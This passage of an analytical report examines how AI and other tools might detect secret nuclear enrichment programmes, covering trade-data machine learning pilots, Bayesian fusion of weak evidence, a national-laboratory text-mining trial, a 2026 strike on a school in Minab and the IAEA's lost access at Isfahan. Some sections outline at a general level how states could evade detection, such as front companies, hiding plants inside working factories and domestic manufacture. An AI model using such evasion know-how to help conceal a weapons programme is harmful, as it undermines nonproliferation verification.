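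### Two orders for aluminium tubes

North Korea and Iraq both ordered aluminium tubes that looked suitable for centrifuges, but Iraq's were for rocket motors. The dimensions of North Korea's tubes matched the Pakistani design it had chosen, and the order turned out to be a good sign of enrichment. Samples of the tubes that North Korea later gave the United States had highly enriched uranium on them.

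Montgomery, who recounts both cases, thinks governments could have constrained North Korea's programme if they had handled the tube intelligence better. The Iraqi order shows why that is hard. North Korea's tubes were for centrifuges and Iraq's were not, so analysts can neither treat every such order as proof of centrifuges nor safely dismiss it.

The value of a purchase as evidence depends on a comparison:

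distinctiveness = chance that a state with a secret plant makes the purchase ÷ chance that a state without one makes it

An order for tubes is stronger evidence of a centrifuge program when the tubes have few other uses, but some can also be used in rockets. Better software could compare a tube's exact dimensions with those of every known centrifuge and rocket, but this would not show its purpose if the tube fits both. In the North Korean case, uranium on the tube samples settled the question, and customs records could not have contained that evidence.

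### What an algorithm does with the records

Software can help recognise the same company in different records, check whether goods match their description, and pick out unusual patterns of trade. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports results for the first and last of these from a two-year pilot project by two non-profit groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS. The project used commercially available records of individual shipments.

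One firm may appear under many spellings, so a simple search for a blacklisted name will miss some of them. The project trained a model that also used details such as addresses, goods and trading partners. It found 12,000 more shipments by companies already on watch lists, which about doubled the number flagged. In one batch of 6,179 new shipments, the model flagged 46. Analysts checked them in about an hour and found two mistakes.

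Those results are good, but the task was easier than finding a secret programme. The American or Japanese government had already identified the companies, and the model performed poorly at finding new ones. The two mistakes also don't show how many relevant shipments the model overlooked.

C4ADS started with 55 known buyers for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Analysts listed their foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani companies with the same suppliers. They searched 36,000 shipments, identified 3,080 more companies and ranked them by risk. The US Commerce Department added at least six of the high-risk companies to its export control list during the research.

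This method depends on some known buyers to start from. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and governments have watched its purchasing for decades, but a state that has just begun a secret programme may have no blacklisted companies.

The project's other model, an autoencoder, needed less prior information. An autoencoder compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. The engineers trained it on shipments by companies with no reported links to a weapons programme, so it became good at rebuilding ordinary records. A record that it rebuilt badly was probably unusual. The model produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of trade data, and the Commerce Department later listed at least four of the companies it had flagged.

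One lead was a company about half an hour from a nuclear research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, valves and measuring devices, but the analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers. It had no recorded trade with known buyers, so the supplier search would have missed it. The United States later took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers over other proliferation cases.

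If each lead was a separate company, about one in twelve ended up on the American list, compared with about one in 500 of the names from the supplier search. The second figure makes that search look worse than it was, because analysts did not treat all 3,080 names as equally suspicious. A government listing is also an imperfect test, because officials may leave a guilty company off the list to keep watching it or add an innocent one by mistake. Any secret buyers not yet identified were also in the training data as examples of normal trade, which could have taught the model to overlook similar companies.

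### Matching goods to their descriptions

Checking the goods is harder because customs officials and export control officials classify them differently. Customs codes exist mainly to set tariffs, so they sort products by industry and material, while control lists sort them by technical performance. Christopher Nelson explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that one controlled product may be shipped under many customs codes, and one code may cover both controlled goods and many harmless ones. Depleted uranium is a rare exception with its own code. Exporters also choose the codes themselves and can enter the wrong one by accident or on purpose.

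Nelson, a former nuclear trade analyst at the IAEA, proposed training a separate model for each important controlled product. Customs officials would collect records of past licensed exports of the product, along with ordinary shipments under the same customs codes. The model would learn how the two groups differ in value, weight, quantity and destination, then flag unlicensed shipments that resemble the licensed ones. Controlled goods often travel in smaller quantities at higher prices, so the model may be able to distinguish them from ordinary goods.

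The proposal would have to work with very lopsided data, because only 2.7 percent of American exports by value had a government licence in 2018. A model that labelled every shipment harmless would be right about 97.3 percent of exports by value but would detect no controlled shipments. Nelson suggested adding artificial examples of controlled shipments to balance the data, but called the study a theoretical exercise and did not test the proposal on customs records. The model would also be trained on data from exporters who had applied for licences, and a smuggler's shipments may look different.

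Language models could check whether a product's written description matches its customs code. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested models on 200 American customs rulings. Their own model chose the correct six-digit international code 57.5 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking 55.5 percent. The rulings cover products that importers had been unsure about, so ordinary goods should be easier, and newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would not solve the problem Nelson describes, because the correct code for a valve rarely indicates whether the valve is good enough for an enrichment plant.

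### How much of this works today

*Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) found that open trade statistics can help predict the proliferation risk that comes with nuclear power development. The most informative category was explosives for signalling, ahead of nuclear reactors and their parts. Signalling explosives are not used to enrich uranium, so the category probably stands in for something broader, such as military activity or a type of industry. Predictions of this kind might help an agency decide which countries to study, but they would not identify which shipments to inspect, and recent academic work has not shown that a model can find a hidden plant from trade data.

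Researchers have tried similar methods on other illegal trade. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes a search for suspicious exports of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its risk scores are statistical, and specialists in customs and chemicals still have to decide whether a flagged shipment is illegal.

Some attempts to detect proliferation risks with machine learning have failed. Montgomery cites a study by the Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States in which machine learning applied to news articles missed risks that were already known.

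Intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Allison and Herzog write that agencies already use pattern recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping data, but how often it succeeds is secret. The public evidence for finding nuclear buyers therefore comes largely from the 2021 pilot, whose models are several generations older than today's. Current models can read invoices in many languages and investigate a company much faster than an analyst, so follow-up work should take analysts far less time. No published measurement cited here shows how many more secret buyers these models would find.

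AI can also help the buyers. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, warn that it could improve forged certificates, though they also expect it to help detect false credentials. If convincing paperwork becomes easy to produce, a company's lack of a public record will be a less useful warning sign. Arterburn and colleagues add that governments may restrict access to their trade data or publish less detail. A state hiding a nuclear program could do this with its own import records, leaving analysts to rely on exporting countries' records.

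### When a state makes its own parts

All these methods depend on the state buying something distinctive. Allison and Herzog argue that AI combined with automated manufacturing could let states make enrichment parts domestically and so bypass trade controls. A state that needs only ordinary metal, common machine tools and a design file has no reason to order finished tubes whose dimensions reveal their purpose.

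Trade monitoring had this weakness long before AI. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can make a basic centrifuge without restricted imports, a patient government could already avoid most of the purchases that exposed Khan's customers. Monitoring has worked best against states that bought abroad to save time or because they lacked the industry to make what they needed. Automation could reduce the number of such states, which is the strongest reason to expect trade monitoring to become less useful.

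Montgomery replies that home production requires new purchases, and Libya's experience supports him. Libya tried to reduce its dependence on foreign parts by acquiring a workshop, through the Khan network, to make centrifuge parts that it could not get elsewhere. According to the police report, the machines came from Spain and Italy, and seven or eight Libyan technicians travelled to Spain twice to learn how to use one of them.

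Some of the new purchases would reveal much more than others. Montgomery expects orders for certain metal powders, the raw material for 3D printing, to serve as warnings, as orders for some aluminium tubes once did. But powder is less informative because it can be made into almost anything, while a tube's dimensions give a clue to the machine it is for.

Powder orders also become less distinctive as civilian printing spreads. Suppose half of all states with a secret plant order a particular powder, along with one in twenty states without one. An order then multiplies the odds of a secret plant by 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05). If civilian industry grows until half of the states without a secret plant order the powder too, the multiplier falls to 1 and an order is no longer evidence of a plant. Unusual quantities, or a buyer with no civilian customers, might still stand out.

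Machine tools are already common. The factory in Malaysia used commercial machines that many workshops own, and a state has to buy such a machine only once to make parts for years. Montgomery suggests export controls on printers that can make large, complex components, and better checks on how buyers use them. That should work while few companies make or own those printers. Once they are common, officials would learn more from records of service visits, spare parts and training, if manufacturers keep those records and share them.

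Trade monitoring would miss a centrifuge design sent as a digital file, because the file never passes through customs. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was already in electronic form. An intelligence service that intercepted a complete centrifuge design would have better evidence than any tube order could provide, because such a file has hardly any innocent explanation outside the enrichment industry.

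Computing power is probably the least useful thing to watch. Millions of businesses buy or rent it, and a small enrichment project would need too little to stand out. Requests to a commercial AI service might reveal more, but only if the state used one.

Uranium remains distinctive because automation cannot replace it and civilian industry outside the nuclear sector uses little of it. Smugglers can still move it, however. Libya obtained about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride through the Khan network in 2000 and 2001. The IAEA worked out the transport route but, as of 2008, still could not confirm where the material came from, despite Libya's cooperation. In 2002, Libya also received small amounts of other uranium compounds with labels that disguised their contents.

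As more of the equipment for making bomb material comes into ordinary industrial use, analysts will have to rely more on combinations of purchases. Thousands of firms import lathes, valves or measuring devices, but far fewer import all of them, have no visible customers and are located half an hour from an enrichment plant.

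## Combining weak evidence without drowning in false alarms

Outsiders have rarely exposed a secret nuclear site with only one kind of evidence. In both Iraq and Syria, they had to combine several. Intelligence agencies call this fusion, and it is the strongest reason to expect AI to help the searchers more than the hiders. A state might explain away a warm roof, an odd purchase or a high krypton reading, but it would struggle to explain why all three point to the same place. Software might be able to check every building in a country against images, trade records and air samples, which no team of people could do.

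### How evidence adds up

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. For example, a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each independent source

The prior odds describe what an analyst believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe what the analyst should believe afterwards. A source's likelihood ratio is the chance that it gives a particular result at a real plant, divided by the chance of the same result at an innocent site. A purchase's likelihood ratio is the same as its distinctiveness.

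Because the ratios multiply, weak evidence can build up quickly. Suppose a trace is ten times as common at hidden plants as at other buildings. One such trace would raise odds of one in a million to one in 100,000, which nobody would act on. Six independent traces of the same strength would bring the odds to even. If each trace were only three times as common at hidden plants, it would take thirteen.

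A negative result is also evidence. If a detector finds 90 percent of plants and hardly ever gives a false alarm, a negative result cuts the odds that a plant exists to about a tenth of what they were. But it is much weaker evidence if the state knows how to defeat the detector, for example by capturing the krypton a plant releases.

### One plant among a million buildings

Suppose a country has a million industrial buildings, and one of them hides an enrichment plant. A model that analyzes satellite images flags 90 percent of real plants, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand of the other buildings. Its likelihood ratio is 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), which would make it a very good detector.

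The model would still flag about 1,000 innocent buildings. The real plant would probably be on the list, but each flagged building would have only a 0.09 percent chance of being the plant. False alarms would far outnumber the real find because the base rate, the share of examined buildings that are real plants, is so low.

If analysts also have equally accurate trade records, and the mistakes in the two sources are unrelated, the trade records would wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the 1,000 innocent buildings on the list, or about one. A building that both sources flag would have about a 45 percent chance of being the plant, because the odds are one in a million times 900 times 900, or 0.81 to 1.

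The result is much worse if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes. Factories that look like enrichment plants may also buy similar equipment, because they do similar work. Suppose the trade records wrongly flag 10 percent of the innocent buildings that the image model has already flagged. About 100 false alarms would remain, and a building flagged by both sources would have only a 0.8 percent chance of being the plant. The trade records could still have a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent across the country, but for buildings the image model had flagged, their likelihood ratio would be 9 instead of 900.

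| Evidence | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance of flagging the real plant | Chance that a flagged building is the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model alone | about 1,000 | 90% | 0.09% |
| Image model and independent trade records | about 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Image model and trade records with overlapping mistakes | about 100 | 81% | 0.8% |

Independence therefore matters more than the number of sources. Even three extra sources with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would raise the odds less than one independent source with a ratio of 900, since 9 × 9 × 9 is 729.

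Adding sources also makes analysts more likely to miss the real plant if they require every source to agree. With two sources, the chance of flagging it falls from 90 to 81 percent, and with five it falls to 59 percent. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is better because strong evidence from one source can then outweigh a negative result from another.

The example also assumes that the country definitely has a hidden plant. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the 45 percent would fall to about 7.5 percent. A good tip raises the probability. If an informant correctly places the plant in a town with 100 industrial buildings, a building flagged by the image model alone has a 90 percent chance of being the plant. Lewis's team had this kind of help at Kangson.

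### Which sources can a state corrupt together?

Sources that look separate may depend on the same decision by the state. If the builders made a plant look like a warehouse, five AI models studying images from five satellites may all miss it. A front company's customs forms, invoices, website and entry in the company register may all be the work of the same few people. Dozens of news outlets may repeat one leak. Montgomery adds that states can use AI to make deepfakes and spread disinformation as cover for a weapons programme.

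A state can also weaken several sources at once by putting the plant inside a working factory. The heat, the deliveries and the purchases of machine tools would then all have an ordinary explanation. If this cut the chance of detecting the plant from 90 to 30 percent each for images and trade records, the chance of detecting it in both would fall from 81 to 9 percent.

Searchers can look for pairs of sources where hiding from one makes a state more visible to the other. Equipment for capturing krypton, for example, may show up in trade records. Digging a plant into a hillside hides the building, but satellites can photograph the excavation.

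An informant inside the programme is especially valuable because altering a roof or an invoice does not change what that person knows. But automation may reduce the number of potential informants by letting a plant run with fewer staff.

Analysts can also make the same mistakes. When experts all discounted electromagnetic separation in Iraq, their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one expert's opinion. The IAEA also relies on governments for intelligence, so if two governments pass on the same informant's story without naming the source, the agency may count it as two pieces of evidence.

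### The Savannah River trial

In 2020 and 2021 the Savannah River National Laboratory and Virginia Tech tried to build a system that would find nuclear programmes by combining public sources. *Machine Learning Using Open Data Sources for Detection of Nuclear Proliferation Activities* (Danielson, Pike and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's first year. The team tested the system on a known case. On 10 May 2018 the US government had announced plans to make plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, known as pits, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The researchers wanted to know whether earlier tweets and news articles could have revealed the plan.

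The researchers mainly used word embedding models, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They trained models on text from successive periods and tracked how the relationships between terms changed. If the lists for "pit production" and "Savannah River Site" became more similar, that might indicate activity at the site. For news articles, they also looked for sudden changes in how often two names appeared together.

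The 2021 report's summary and conclusions describe early results that the team found promising, from a prototype that could not yet combine its two sources. They do not mention the missed proliferation risks that Montgomery cites the report for.

A year later, *Machine Learning Modeling Pipeline for Extracting Nuclear Proliferation Events of Interest* (Danielson, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) reported the final results. The system found signs of the plan in both tweets and news articles before the announcement. The link between the site and pit production was already strong in tweets in 2016, but the warning in news articles came only one month ahead.

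Neither result shows that the system could find a secret plant. The Savannah River Site was already well known for its plutonium work, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains the early link in the tweets. The model might have made the same link even if the government had never planned to make pits there. In the news, the system picked out a story that journalists had already reported. One of the articles, published on 1 May 2018, named Savannah River as one of two candidate sites and said that a decision was due within days.

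The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. They took their search terms partly from government documents about pit production, including a 2020 draft environmental study of the plant they were trying to predict. Someone looking for an unknown plant would have no such document. However, the team repeated the tweet analysis without site and organisation names in the search terms, and concluded that the names were helpful but not essential.

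With more than 3 million tweets and 12 million articles, the team found it difficult to measure how many relevant events the system missed or how often it was wrong. Instead, specialists reviewed a selection of the results and judged that more than half of the events were relevant and about a quarter were noise. That would be a good result for a research tool, but it is a poor guide to the false alarm rate in a search for hidden plants, because almost all of the relevant events were ordinary news about known American sites. The output also included job advertisements, one of them for an executive assistant. Hiring can be a useful clue, since a new programme needs specialists, but a large site is always hiring.

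The trial did not test the case for fusion either. By the end of the second year, people still had to compare the findings from tweets and news by hand. In the first year, the researchers combined two ways of ranking the same news articles, one based on word embeddings and the other on keywords. This raised the quality score from 0.877 to 0.893, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The high starting score left little room for improvement, and two methods that use the same articles can't add much independent evidence.

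In *Natural Language Processing for Text-Based Event Extraction*, Danielson and Deschaine (2023) later tested the system on civilian power reactors that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was planning or building in Turkey, Finland, Hungary and Egypt. The system found every milestone on the researchers' list. In Turkey it also picked up protests, lawsuits and forged regulatory documents. But these were public projects, and the researchers built their list from known events. They noted that the earlier trial had used the "widely open data environment" of the US government and that the system needed testing where information might be more restricted.

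Language is another limit. Danielson (2022) explains in *A Semi-Automated Approach for Curating a Glossary of Key Terms* that the project's search of news and other web pages returned only English articles. Tweets in other languages appeared mainly when they contained English hashtags. The first signs of a secret plant might well be in a local newspaper or a job advertisement in the country's own language. Modern language models can read those easily, so this problem should be much smaller now, although the models still can't read information that a government has kept out of print.

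### Tools for analysts at the laboratories and the IAEA

Other American laboratories have worked on narrower tasks. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes five text tools in development at the Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories. One sorts documents by whether they concern nuclear topics. Another checks whether papers under the same name are by the same person, which could help analysts notice when a group of specialists changes field or stops publishing. A third extracts data from tables. According to the paper, safeguards information is still processed mostly by hand, but its growing volume will make automation necessary.

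The IAEA can combine its inspectors' samples, the accounts that states submit, satellite images and published research. These come from different sources, so they should share fewer errors than the outputs of five models given the same photograph. But the agency has to be able to defend its conclusions to the state it suspects, so it cannot accuse a government of hiding a plant just because a model gave a building a high score.

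Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2022) described a tool called AJAX that addresses part of this problem by retrieving documents with evidence for its answers. An analyst can then judge whether the documents support the conclusion and check whether they are independent. If four documents all quote the same press release, the analyst can count them as one source. Montgomery warns that AI's fragility and lack of transparency may reduce confidence in its results, and tools like AJAX are a reasonable response.

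Governments would still have to agree on how to balance false alarms against missed plants, and Kim points out that it is unclear who should make that choice. States without nuclear weapons may already feel the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair because it lets five countries keep theirs. Kim expects some of these states to object to stronger monitoring while those five make little progress on disarmament. He suggests that states without nuclear weapons help develop the systems and set the standards.

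### Can AI agents replace the missing analysts?

If an analyst needed two weeks to investigate each building on a list of 1,000 suspicious ones, the work would take more than 40 years. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do much of this research in parallel and at far lower cost. They can look up the owner of a building, translate its website, search for photographs of the interior and compare old satellite images with new ones.

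Even the older automated tools in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2021 trade project could save analysts hundreds of hours, according to the organization's *Process Identified Previously Unknown Companies Procuring Sensitive Technology*. Physics Today reported that the project's researchers used several sources to fill gaps and confirm details. Agents could now do this kind of checking for every name on a list.

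Suppose agents find an innocent explanation for 95 percent of the image model's false alarms and wrongly dismiss a real plant 10 percent of the time. About 50 innocent buildings would remain. Each building left on the list would have only a 1.6 percent chance of being the plant, but a government could study 50 buildings closely. If it then checked them against an independent source as good as the trade records in the earlier example, a building still under suspicion after every stage would have about a 94 percent chance of being the plant. The whole process would have a 73 percent chance of finding the plant.

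So cheap labour could largely solve the problem of long lists, but it can't create evidence that nobody has collected. If a building has no website and no photographs of its interior, a thousand agents will find as little about it as one analyst would. Learning more requires a new image, an air sample, an informant or a visit, and a visit usually depends on the suspected state's permission.

Agents may also be easier to fool in bulk, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a front company has a convincing website and a few years of invented news coverage, every copy may accept the company as legitimate. Using different models would help a little, though they would still be reading the same website. Human analysts should recheck a random sample of the buildings that the agents dismissed, as they should with satellite images that a model did not flag.

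### The strike on a school in Minab

A US missile strike in 2026 showed what can go wrong when people combine intelligence quickly and act on it. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as an AI-powered program for data fusion and decision support. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

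The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times found that the images they used were seven years old.

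Reports differ on how much AI was to blame for the deadly Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information. Public sources showed a school, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review spoke of a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

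These accounts are compatible, because software can work as designed and still produce a terrible recommendation from an old record, particularly if its users assume that somebody has checked the record. One recent photograph would have been more useful than all of the reviews, which were not independent evidence if each relied on the same outdated entry.

The same faults could occur in a search for secret nuclear plants, although there would usually be more time than on the first day of a war, and a mistake would not normally kill anyone. A government might keep trade records, images and informants' reports in separate databases, and a note in one could clear a building that the others had flagged. A wrong label could also survive for years as agencies copied it from one another. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came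 from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thought it mattered most whether anyone checked the results afterwards.

The cost of a mistake should determine how much evidence a government needs before it acts. A simple rule compares two kinds of harm:

act if the odds that the site is real > harm of acting against an innocent site ÷ harm of leaving a real plant alone

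Taking another satellite image costs little, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a site is a secret plant may justify it. Asking for an inspection requires better evidence, because a false accusation can damage the IAEA's standing and make the state less willing to cooperate. Bombing a site requires far stronger evidence than that. A site with a 45 percent chance of being a secret plant would deserve urgent investigation, but a government that bombed every such site would hit the wrong target more than half the time.

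## From discovery to action in time

A government that wants strong evidence before it acts needs time to collect it, and the secret plant keeps operating in the meantime. A discovery is useful only if it leaves enough time to confirm what the site is, agree on a response and carry it out.

### How much time a discovery leaves

Suppose a secret programme takes L months to produce its first significant quantity, and other governments need r months to confirm a discovery and respond. They then have to discover the programme in its first L − r months. The detection hazard, h, is the chance per month that somebody discovers a running programme. If it stays the same throughout,

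chance of discovery in time = 1 − exp(−h × (L − r))

The exponential term is the chance that the programme goes unnoticed for those first L − r months. If L is no longer than r, even discovery on the first day comes too late.

Nobody has measured h, so the numbers below are illustrations. A hazard of 0.05 means roughly a 5 percent chance of discovery each month. A response time of six months roughly fits two past cases. Inspectors reached Natanz about six months after Iranian exiles named it in 2002, and Israel bombed al-Kibar within about six months after the United States concluded it was a reactor.

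| Programme length | Detection hazard | Response time | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.05 | 6 months | 78% |
| 12 months | 0.05 | 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 6 months | 45% |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 6 months | 78% |
| 12 months | 0.05 | 3 months | 36% |

Searchers have 30 useful months to find the 36-month programme and only six to find the 12-month one. Production is three times faster, but the useful time shrinks to a fifth because the response still takes six months. To restore the 78 percent chance of finding the programme in time, searchers would need a monthly detection hazard of 0.25, five times the original.

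Faster production can therefore lower the chance of catching a programme in time even if every sensor improves. If AI doubled the detection hazard, the chance of catching the 12-month programme in time would rise to 45 percent, still far below the 78 percent for the original 36-month programme. Doubling the hazard can offset a cut in production time from 36 months to 21, but no larger cut.

Twelve months is an extreme case for a state starting from nothing. It is more plausible for a state that already has trained staff, spare centrifuges or a stock of partly enriched uranium. The earlier example, in which AI and automated manufacturing shortened a programme from five years to three, is less alarming. At a hazard of 0.05, the chance of discovery in time would fall from 93 to 78 percent, and searchers could reverse that loss by raising the hazard to 0.09.

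The chance of discovery in time also depends on which months the state saves. A constant monthly hazard of 0.05 can't be right for small experiments, because Iran's 18 years of hidden work would then have had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of escaping notice. Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.01 during two years of development and 0.05 during the three years of manufacture and production that follow. The chance of discovery in time is then 82 percent. Today's AI could plausibly shorten the development stage, but halving it would reduce the chance only to 80 percent, since outsiders can see little at that stage. If automation also halved the two years of manufacture and installation, the chance would fall to 64 percent.

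A state in a hurry might also be easier to spot, because it has to fit its purchases and building work into fewer months. If a 12-month programme left as many traces as a 36-month one, its hazard would be 0.15 and the chance of catching it in time would be 59 percent. That is well above 26 percent but still below 78 percent, because half of the traces would appear in the last six months, too late for a response.

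### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

Confirming a discovery can take far longer than six months, as a plant in the Iranian city of Isfahan shows. Iran itself declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and inspectors planned to visit the next day. But Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the visit never took place.

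The IAEA already knew less about Iran than it once had. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and a rule that requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. But inspectors still visited the declared plants often. Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports hundreds of inspections and more than 1,000 person-days of work a year.

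The June 2025 strikes ended most of that. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to restart inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted a new resolution on Iran.

In February 2026 the agency asked again to see the Isfahan plant. It offered to start by examining the design information elsewhere, such as at the Iranian nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Iran replied that the plant had come under military attack, but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections. By early June its staff had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, one of 22 nuclear facilities Iran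 has declared. Four of the 22 are for enrichment.

By 13 November 2026, seventeen months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, no inspector had seen it. The agency told its member states that day that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, though a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it in the tunnels.

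The tunnels matter because Iran also stored enriched uranium there. The agency last estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025, including the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 percent material. They should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), but have not been able to since the strikes. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that it believed a significant amount was in the tunnel complex. The Jerusalem Post reported that diplomats thought the complex had survived the 2025 strikes largely unharmed.

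A working enrichment plant next to a stock of 60 percent uranium would be the hardest case for the timing model. Most of the enrichment would already be done, so L would be short, and the material might be moved to the plant without satellites detecting it. No source cited here provides evidence that the plant is working.

In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, which led the agency to ask Iran for access. After the second war began, the agency saw no more movement at Isfahan or Natanz, a diplomat said in Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. An AI model could watch the entrance every day and count the trucks, but it could not tell whether they were carrying uranium or rubble. Inspectors have to go in and measure the material to establish how much is there.

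The case is much weaker evidence about national intelligence services, because American or Israeli agencies may know exactly where the plant is and what it contains without having told the IAEA. It is also a poor test of how well anyone can find a hidden plant, since Iran itself announced that the plant existed. It does test whether outsiders can confirm a plant's status without going there, and the IAEA could not do so with commercial images alone.

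### When the response stalls

Iran blames its attackers for the loss of access. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state media outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In September he had called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

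The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which must have set production back. But they also ended the inspections that had let outsiders know where the uranium was, so any new secret work will be harder to confirm, which could slow the response to it.

The diplomatic route is slow too. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities. It did so again in June 2026 over the loss of access, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council. At a Council meeting in October,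 Grossi asked for immediate access, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported, but inspectors still had none by mid-November.

North Korea is an even clearer case of discovery without a response. Analysts know where its enrichment plants are and can watch them grow, but no government has stopped them. Raising the chance of detection changes very little for a state like that.

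### Inspection rights that end at the fence

In peacetime, how long it takes to confirm a suspicion depends largely on what the state has agreed to let inspectors see. Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a separate safeguards agreement in July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, 2026). Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but no Additional Protocol, and the new deal does not require one.

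The safeguards text gives inspectors strong rights at the sites it covers. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. Enrichment and reprocessing could take place only on covered sites. Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide at a plant that inspectors could enter the next day.

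But a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it elsewhere. Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) explains that the text covers only the sites where the two countries work together. It leaves out uranium mines and mills and some research, and gives inspectors no right to visit an undeclared site when there is evidence of secret work. The Additional Protocol covers those activities and grants that access. Without the protocol, the agency can still request a special inspection, but it would have to negotiate access with the government it suspects.

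The timing model gives a rough estimate of how much such a delay reduces the chance of discovery in time. For a 24-month programme, again with a hazard of 0.05, that chance is 59 percent if the response takes six months. If arguments about access add another year, it falls to 26 percent. Doubling the hazard with better sensors would raise it only to 45 percent, so the right to a prompt visit, which would avoid the extra year, would help more.

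Grossi called the arrangement "very satisfactory" for this agreement, but accepted that the Additional Protocol gives more access. He is a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least to accept his candidacy, so his endorsement deserves some caution. His view is reasonable for the covered sites, where inspectors would get quicker access than Saudi Arabia's existing agreement requires. The Trump administration also says the verification is adequate.

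The Arms Control Association worries most that the deal combines this gap with a possible route to American enrichment technology. If Saudi Arabia used that technology at a declared plant, its engineers could learn skills that would shorten a secret programme elsewhere. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. As of 18 November 2026, Congress had not approved the agreement and the IAEA's board still had to approve the safeguards text.

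Dozens of other states lack an Additional Protocol. In those states, if an AI system correctly identified a suspicious warehouse, the agency would have good reason to ask for a visit but no right to make one.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

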